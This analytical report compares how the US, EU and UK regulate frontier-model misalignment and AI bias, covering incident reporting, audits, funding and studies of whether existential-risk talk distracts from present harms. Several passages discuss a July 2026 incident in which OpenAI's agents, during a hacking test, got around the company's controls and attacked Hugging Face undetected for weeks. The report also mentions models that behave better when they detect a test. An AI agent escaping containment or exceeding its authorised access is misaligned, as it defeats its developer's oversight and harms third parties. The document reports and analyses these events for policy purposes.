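Nobody can measure dangerousness directly before a model exists, so all these laws start from the amount of computation used in training. The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much, and lets the European Commission designate less heavily trained models too.

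The main duties in the state laws apply only to large frontier developers, meaning companies that trained a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares start-ups, but revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory could train an extremely capable model before selling anything. California and New York would still require that laboratory to report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

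Companies may also learn to build dangerous models with less computation. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and could require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

### What the companies have to do

The main duties are similar in the three states and stricter in Europe. The table gives the position for the largest developers.

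| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
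| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.01 percent of a year's revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million. A state could fine a company for several violations, but the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fines.

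The main duty under the state laws is to publish a frontier AI framework, a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, sets out what the plan must contain. The company must describe how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects the trained model from theft. The plan must also cover the company's internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them.

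These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Misalignment can therefore count as a catastrophic risk, but an agent that cheats on its tests or deletes one customer's database does not.

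SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a substantial public danger, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report it internally. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff can use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) has no whistleblower section. Illinois protects employees, but lawyers disagree about when the protection starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028.

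### Whether the July attack was reportable

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful test of the reporting rules because regulators would want to hear about such an event. SB 53 was already in force, and New York's amended Act, which applies from January 2027, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

Most parts of that definition require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and the July attack is not known to have caused any of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, during a test of hacking ability rather than deception. But Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and a company's lawyers could argue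 that finding a way through a barrier is not deception. OpenAI published its own account of the attack, but another company could plausibly have concluded that it had nothing to report.

This gap is serious because developers can only learn about catastrophic misalignment from smaller failures, and the definition leaves out most of those. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months, but they can propose a different schedule, and the public cannot see the summaries. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

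A shorter reporting deadline would not fix the definition of a critical incident. New York's 72-hour period starts when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. OpenAI staff saw signs of unauthorised activity in May but did not uncover it until July, so better monitoring would have saved far more time than the 12-day difference between California's deadline and New York's.

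### Promises that companies write themselves

None of the three state laws sets a level of misalignment above which a company may not release a model. Each company chooses its own thresholds and precautions. A large developer can be fined for breaking its framework or making materially false statements about it, so the framework is more than a public-relations document. But a company can reduce its risk of breaking the framework by promising very little. The laws therefore give companies a reason to write cautious, vague plans, especially if their lawyers expect the state to check them closely.

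Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the pledge had been part of a framework under SB 53, the law would have required Anthropic only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

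Anthropic's reasoning had some merit, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But this risk is also the best argument for a common legal standard. A rule that applied to every leading developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, while a law that enforces each company's own plan leaves that disadvantage in place.

Legislators had a practical reason not to set such a standard, since there is no agreed test for alignment. A regulator can calculate an impact ratio for a hiring tool and argue about whether 0.8 is the right threshold, but it has no comparable number for a model that may behave better when it detects a test. A poorly chosen pass mark could do harm, because developers would train their models to reach it and the public might mistake a pass for proof of safety.

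However, the lack of an alignment test is a much weaker reason to avoid rules on containment. An inspector can check whether a company monitors its agents, isolates its test systems and can quickly shut down a run, without knowing what the model would do if it escaped. For example, a law could have required OpenAI to run its existing monitoring system during the July tests.

The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, demand access to their models for evaluation, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act doesn't define how much systemic risk is too much, so the Commission has no agreed measure for deciding when to use these powers. Developers can show compliance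 by following a voluntary code of practice, which lets them set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though the EU's AI Office can challenge those criteria.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), with support from both safety advocates and parts of the industry. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier laws that rely on companies' own documents.

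Every year from January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

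These rules avoid some of the failures of New York City's hiring law. An employer there can decide that the law doesn't apply to it, or pay for an audit and never post the result. A frontier developer in Illinois will find it much harder to skip its report unnoticed, since the state will know which few companies should have sent one in. But the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Each company will also choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

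California has started by regulating AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Auditors who check compliance with the state's AI laws will have to register, and they may not review their own earlier work or audit a company in which they have a conflict of interest. Registration was due to start in January 2029, but nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered some of the deadlines brought forward by about a year. Neither law requires developers to be audited, but an audit may reduce a developer's liability if its system causes harm.

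Newsom's order also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that these include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. The recommendations would address the main weakness of SB 53, but they are only proposals.

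### The White House accord

The federal government prefers voluntary commitments. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An order cannot repeal a state law, but a court or Congress could block one. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

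On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says the companies endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The accord calls for an external auditor, which neither California nor New York requires, so it could be useful if the companies follow it. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that abandoned it would lose some goodwill in Washington, while one that broke its published framework in California could face a fine and a public lawsuit. The accord is therefore a poor substitute for the state laws, even though their fines are small.

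### How much compliance would achieve

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws whose main duties are in force, and almost no public evidence shows what it has changed. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge. California's emergency office will begin annual reports on critical incidents in January 2027, and New York's will follow a year later. California's reports will contain only anonymised totals, and both states exempt the incident reports from public-records requests. A low total could mean that models are safe, companies are not reporting, or the definition of a critical incident excludes most failures.

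Developers were also already doing much of what SB 53 requires. According to the statute, the major developers had voluntarily published frameworks before it passed. For those companies, the law's main effect may be to make it harder to stop publishing or to mislead people about what they do. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case so far of safety tests delaying a frontier model, but OpenAI itself set the "bar" that the model failed to meet.

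Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier laws cover companies responsible for 80 percent of the risk, that 90 percent of this risk comes from companies that comply, and that compliance cuts their share by 1 percent. The laws would then remove

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.72 percent

of the yearly probability of catastrophe. Perfect compliance would raise this only to 0.8 percent. If better standards made compliance reduce the risk by 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the total would rise to 3.6 percent. In the similar calculation for discrimination law, better inspections quadrupled the harm prevented. A government with more to spend on frontier laws should therefore probably put it into tests and containment standards before inspectors, while one enforcing hiring law should do the opposite.

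Frontier laws are easier to enforce because they cover few companies, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to work as a national standard, since developers operate across the country. But enforcing these laws achieves little because the duty they impose is weak.

### Whether only disclosure survives

The record in California and New York closely resembles that of Colorado, which replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with a duty to inform people. In all three states, politicians gave up a demanding rule about conduct and kept requirements for notices, reports or published plans. Companies object less to describing what they do than to changing it, and legislators find it easier to specify what companies must describe than to define "unreasonable risk" or "reasonable care".

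The claim that only disclosure survives fairly describes several American compromises, but it is too strong as a general rule. Illinois added audits to its frontier law and also prohibits employers from using AI in discriminatory ways. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, but kept its duty to reduce systemic risks and began enforcing it on schedule. Some disclosure was also lost, because California made the assessments of internal use confidential.

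Disclosure is also more useful under discrimination law, which prohibits the harm itself, than under the state frontier laws, which mostly prohibit hiding it. A rejected applicant who obtains evidence of bias can use it in a claim under Title VII. Someone who finds a frontier developer's framework inadequate has no comparable claim. The RAISE Act and SB 315 give individuals no right to sue over violations, and the attorney general cannot fine a company just because its plan is poor. Some discrimination duties were weakened or delayed while frontier laws were being passed, but the older prohibitions on discrimination still apply.

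## How risks reach regulatory agendas

Legislators can weaken or strengthen a rule only after someone has proposed it. A risk usually reaches that point in four steps: officials or their advisers name it as a problem, a government makes an institution responsible for it, the risk enters a law or an official code, and the institution receives staff and money. The steps don't always happen in this order, and a risk can stall at any of them. Bias and misalignment have tended to stall at different steps.

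### Naming the risk

American states often begin by asking a committee to study AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up such committees. They read the reports that 18 of the committees had published, sorted the risks in each report into the same 24 categories that Saeri and colleagues' expert panel used, and compared the results with 65 research documents on AI risk. They counted any mention of a risk, however brief.

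Unfair discrimination appeared in 61 percent of the state reports, almost the same share as in the research literature. The risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones appeared in 48 percent of the literature but in none of the state reports.

The comparison is uneven because the 65 documents set out to classify AI risks, so they naturally list more of them than a committee that mainly wants to know how AI could help run a state. But this difference in purpose can't explain the whole pattern, since the committees mentioned AI systems' unequal performance across groups about three times as often as the researchers did. Nearly all the reports also date from 2023 to 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

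Industry was heavily represented on some of these committees. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. That may help explain why the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, but not why they named bias and left out misalignment. A simpler explanation is that states run welfare offices and police forces, where unequal treatment is a familiar complaint.

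Federal officials have named both AI alignment and AI bias as problems. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. A language model scored how well each document covered each of 24 risks. A few sentences counted as minimal coverage, while good coverage required explicit measures with clear procedures, usually a paragraph or more.

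| Risk | Research literature | State reports | Federal documents, any coverage | Federal documents, good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% | 87 (12.7%) | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% | 84 (12.3%) | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% | 38 (5.6%) | 10 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% | 123 (18.0%) | 40 |

Discrimination appeared in more than twice as many federal documents as goal conflict, and nearly four times as many documents covered discrimination well as covered goal conflict well. However, the comparison depends on how broadly misalignment is defined. The dangerous capabilities category, which includes mass harm by misaligned systems, appeared in more documents than discrimination did. Discrimination and misalignment both appeared in far fewer documents than the security of AI systems against attack, which appeared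 in 332.

These counts measure attention in written documents, and they give a presidential order the same weight as a bill on flood forecasting that mentions AI as a possible research topic. An earlier trial of the scoring method compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents. Hung and colleagues' collection also leaves out most general laws, so it misses protections people already have under statutes such as Title VII.

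A government can name a risk without committing to do much about it. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, the state committees usually responded to bias by calling for risk assessments, and often left terms such as "high-risk" undefined. Vermont's committee named several risks but recommended no new AI regulations.

The state reports were also a poor guide to later laws on frontier models. California and Illinois, two of the 18 states, later passed laws covering models that evade human control. In California the idea came from Senator Wiener's bills. A determined legislator can therefore put a risk on the agenda even if the state's own committee has overlooked it.

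Governments that host no frontier laboratory have less reason to put misalignment on their regulatory agendas. The African Union's continental AI strategy, which its member states endorsed in 2024, is mainly about using AI for development and building the skills, data and computing power this requires. Iluobe and Selvan's study of African priorities leaves misaligned systems to international coordination. A national regulator is unlikely to spend much time on a risk it can't act on alone, even if the risk is serious.

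### Giving an institution the job

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to study criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

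Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such an institute. His department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded new ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

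Alignment remained on the AI Security Institute's agenda after the change of name. In his letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute lists alignment among its research areas, along with the control of systems that may be somewhat misaligned. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the change a shift away from AI safety, in line with new American priorities. That description is fair for bias but poor for misalignment, since the institute went on to test models for sabotage and unauthorised attacks.

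The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, objected to the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, who accepted that national security was an essential duty but said the government no longer seemed to see discrimination as a priority. He pointed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which described harms from bias as well established. Kyle's letter cited the same report to support studying risks from the models themselves. Both men used the report accurately, so its evidence can't have determined which risks the AI Security Institute should keep.

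The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, objected for a different reason. In a statement that did not mention bias, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier AI in defence, but feared that superficial tests would be used to approve these systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic in the press release that gave the institute's new name.

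It isn't clear how much work on bias the institute gave up. Kyle said its work "won't change", and in a statement to MPs, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, he said the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had concentrated on security from the start. Bhatti, a critic who wanted the institute to promote good uses of AI, agreed, and complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that it was "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks. If they are right, the government mainly dropped a promise to study bias, rather than a large existing programme.

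The timing suggests that politics mattered. Kyle made the change in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and less than a month after Donald Trump returned to office. However, the government gave its own reasons for refusing, including a lack of "practical clarity" about global governance, and the timing alone can't prove that it was following Washington. The rise in capabilities that Kyle described is a good reason to do more work on security, but it doesn't justify doing less on bias, because the evidence of harm from bias had not weakened.

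There is a sensible case for dividing the work. An institute with early access to frontier models is well placed to test them, while bias often depends on how an employer or a welfare office uses a system. But the division only works if another body has the job of reducing bias and enough money to do it.

### Paying for the work

The AI Security Institute reports an annual budget of £66 million and has more than 100 technical staff. The UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts that programme's total funding at just over £465,000. The institute's annual budget is about 140 times that total.

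The ratio exaggerates the difference in funding between alignment and bias, because the institute also studies cyberattacks, manipulation and other risks, and British regulators do some work on discrimination from their ordinary budgets. Comparing research grants is fairer. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes grants of up to £200,000 each for work that included the oversight and control of capable systems. Three grants of that size would cost more than the whole Fairness Innovation Challenge.

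The department that Kyle had made responsible for bias closed in July 2026. The Institute for Government reports that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, divided its functions among other parts of government. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which is close to the prime minister. The fact sheet does not list a new department for the work on bias. The reorganisation followed a change of leader, and there is no sign that new evidence about either risk caused it.

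Britain has given its AI Security Institute a remit, staff and money to work on alignment, but has not passed a binding law on it. The institute tests models before release only if companies agree, and it cannot order a company to withhold a dangerous model. Bias is more often covered by a law with too few resources to enforce it. Colorado, for example, passed a law about automated decisions but funded less than half of one full-time position to enforce it.

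### Writing the risk into a text

The EU AI Act began as a law about how organisations use AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered systems for purposes such as hiring, credit and policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations, with much more urgency after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice with more detail. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

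The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in November 2024, listed both large-scale discrimination and loss of control as systemic risks. The third draft, published in March 2025, would have required developers to assess only four risks in every case: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It moved discrimination to a list of further risks that developers might consider.

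The drafters based this on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination is hard to call specific to those models, because older and weaker ones discriminate too. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo was biased although it was far less capable than later models.

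Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that it was undemocratic for a voluntary code to narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed. Civil-society groups objected that companies could now treat fundamental rights as optional. They had a good textual argument, because the Act's definition refers to effects on fundamental rights, and its introductory recitals give harmful bias and discrimination as an example of the risks that general-purpose models may pose. The drafters also applied their condition unevenly, since they kept manipulation on the required list even though weaker models can produce manipulative text as well.

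The final code, published in July 2025, kept the same four risks. It also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but lets them decide whether any of these qualifies. Discrimination therefore has a somewhat firmer place than in the third draft, but a much weaker one than in the first.

One defence of the final code is that discrimination should be handled under the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which apply directly to hiring and credit. That was reasonable in July 2025 but became less convincing a year later, when the EU postponed those rules.

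Some critics blamed industry because the companies that build the models had their own workshops with the drafters. Those companies certainly wanted fewer obligations. But several of the experts in charge, including Yoshua Bengio, had a background in AI safety and may have regarded loss of control as the better example of a systemic risk. The published drafts can't show which influence mattered more. The change doesn't seem to have followed any new finding that discrimination was less common or less harmful than people had thought.

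### Elections and the meaning of bias

The 2024 American presidential election affected both priorities. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden had told federal agencies to prevent discrimination by algorithms and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Migineishvili and colleagues note that his administration described such policies as barriers to innovation.

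Part of the alignment agenda came back within six months. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on interpretability and control of AI systems, and for tests of frontier models' national-security risks. The plan also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its widely used guide to managing AI risks.

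Bias stayed on the federal agenda, but with a different meaning. An executive order from the same month, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It presented diversity policies as a cause of bias, and gave the example of a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in generated images.

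That failure was real, and the hiring audits somewhat support the worry behind the order, since Gao and colleagues found several models that favoured Black applicants. However, political slant and unequal treatment are different problems. A chatbot could describe history accurately, avoid taking sides, and still give two equally qualified applicants different scores. A government that wanted to prevent unequal treatment in either direction would require tests like those in the audits. The order instead focused on models' output about contested subjects, and companies could largely comply by disclosing the instructions they give their models.

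The administration also tried to stop states from making their own rules. It first supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have withheld federal money from states that disobeyed. Congress rejected the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, the president used his existing powers to issue an order. In it, he set up a Justice Department team to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list state laws that the department considered too burdensome, and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding.

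The December order threatened laws on both problems in principle, but it singled out Colorado's anti-discrimination law for criticism, on the ground that it might force models to give false answers. The Justice Department then chose Colorado for its first court case against a state AI law, although California's law on frontier models had been in force since January, so federal opposition reached bias first. The administration gave legal and ideological reasons. It offered no evidence that the Colorado law had made any system less accurate, and could not have, because the law had never taken effect.

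### Company money and philanthropy

Technology companies and investors have spent heavily to influence who regulates AI. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. It favours a single national policy over separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

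This spending doesn't divide neatly between alignment and bias, because a national law that overrode the states could remove Colorado's notice rules as easily as California's safety frameworks. Industry pressure can also push in opposite directions, since leading AI companies, or the people who run them, have funded both groups.

Europe is a better test of what such pressure achieves. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU for a two-year pause of the AI Act, covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU later delayed only the duties for high-risk systems, so lobbying alone can't explain the outcome. Officials had a practical reason for that delay, because the technical standards were unfinished. They had no equally good reason to delay the duties on systemic risk, since the code of practice already existed.

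Philanthropy has influenced which experts governments hear from. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In 2023 Politico reported that it was also funding a Horizon Institute for Public Service fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would direct legislators towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms. Defenders replied that Congress badly needed technical staff and that the funder did not choose what the fellows worked on.

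Researchers concerned with present harms have wealthy backers too. The Ford and MacArthur foundations helped pay for the launch of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, and in October 2025 another group of ten announced a further $500 million over five years. Those sums cover democracy, education, jobs and culture as well as discrimination, so they can't be compared directly with grants for alignment research.

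Funding from foundations and companies probably matters most at the naming stage, when officials are deciding whom to ask. A foundation can pay for a report or a fellow's salary, but it can't make a legislature pass a bill. Such funding doesn't make a policy idea less sound, which is another reason to assess the evidence for each proposal separately.

### Incidents

Some of the clearest changes to the regulatory agenda followed events that officials could not ignore. After the childcare benefits scandal, the Netherlands gave its data protection authority a new unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The scandal and the official findings about it both supported this change, but the unit did not start work until 2023, two years after the government resigned.

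The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had a quicker effect. By the end of September, Governor Newsom had sped up parts of California's new rules for AI auditors, and the White House had signed its accord with six companies.

Illinois enacted its audit requirement on 6 July, before the attack began, and California and New York already had laws on frontier models. The sponsors of these laws had persuaded legislators with forecasts, expert advice and much smaller failures. The incidents seem to have sped up existing proposals and made an outside auditor acceptable to a federal administration that had spent the previous year opposing state rules.

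Bias is less likely to produce an incident of this kind. A biased hiring tool harms applicants through thousands of separate decisions, usually without their knowledge. The Dutch scandal came to light only because the tax authority demanded ruinous sums from families, who could then find one another with the help of journalists, lawyers and members of parliament. A regulator that waits for a similar event before acting on bias will miss most of the harm, so regular audits for bias matter more than one would judge from the number of scandals.

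## Whether the two priorities compete or support each other

Regular bias audits and misalignment tests both cost money and need expert staff, so many people suspect that governments will fund one at the expense of the other. The editors of *Nature* took this view in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public arguments over extreme risks, quotes their plea to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

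Britain's House of Lords gave policymakers a similar warning, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the near-term risks it meant were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, so a government could follow that advice without doing anything about bias.

### Four versions of the distraction claim

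The distraction claim is that people already harmed by AI would have received more public concern, research effort, money, or time from legislators and officials if fewer people had worried about catastrophe. Evidence about one of these resources doesn't settle the others, since voters could worry about bias as much as before while a ministry moved its staff to something else.

Funding for both fields can grow, and the share for bias can fall, whether or not alignment takes money from bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that total yearly funding for the two problems rises from $10 million to $30 million while the share for bias falls from 50 to 30 percent. Bias then receives $9 million instead of $5 million. Alignment has taken money from bias only if bias would otherwise have received more than $9 million, and bias lost nothing if the new donors cared only about alignment.

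### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every experiment used all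 three ratings.

The existential headlines did change people's minds about existential risk. They raised the rating of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was much less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
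| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18-point increase was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they had tested. The only sign of distraction, the 0.42-point fall, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. These results are good evidence against a large distracting effect, though a small one could still exist. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and expected both kinds to have about equally large impacts if they happened.

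Showing people a few headlines in a survey is a poor model of how officials in a ministry respond to risks. Officials hear about a risk for years from colleagues, lobbyists and advisers. They also have to choose between risks, whereas these rating scales let participants rate every risk as very worrying. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of what happens when people treat AI as human, likewise considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise an open question.

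### Early signs from 2023

Talk of extinction from AI increased sharply in the spring of 2023, which gave people a chance to look beyond surveys for evidence of whether such talk distracts from AI bias. By the end of that year there were five kinds of evidence, all weak.

In policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination as well as safety tests of the largest models. Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month better fits the claim that alignment distracts from bias, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias.

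Google searches and social media followers also showed little sign of distraction. Searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the spring, and several well-known critics of AI companies, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster. But ChatGPT had raised interest in almost everything about AI, so interest in bias might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. After adjusting for general interest in AI, when searches for existential risk were higher, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, tended to be slightly higher and searches for copyright slightly lower. Searches for most other topics had no clear relationship with searches for existential risk.

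Grants to organisations working on present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three. Its grants to DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. But grant decisions can take many months, so some of these may reflect what the foundation thought before the spring.

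The fifth kind of evidence was a comparison with environmental policy, where concern about climate change has not stopped rich countries from reducing air pollution. This comparison is the weakest evidence of the five, because most environmentalists believe that climate change and air pollution are both real problems, while many people who work on AI bias doubt that losing control of AI is a real risk.

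### Money since then

Funding for AI safety has grown rapidly. The donations listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Some money appears twice in these totals, many of the figures are best guesses, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general.

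In October 2025, ten foundations promised $500 million, an average of $100 million a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers' influence* (2025) says they aim to reduce AI developers' control over the technology, a much broader goal than reducing bias. Even allowing for other funders, philanthropists probably spend several times as much on AI safety as on bias.

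A gap in funding doesn't show that one field took the other's money. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. If it spent less on AI safety, the money would be more likely to go to its other causes, such as global health, than to audits of hiring software. Competition is more plausible within a government, where one department may pay for both. Britain has given far more money to its AI Security Institute than to its programme on bias, but there is no evidence that ministers moved money from one to the other.

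### Research effort

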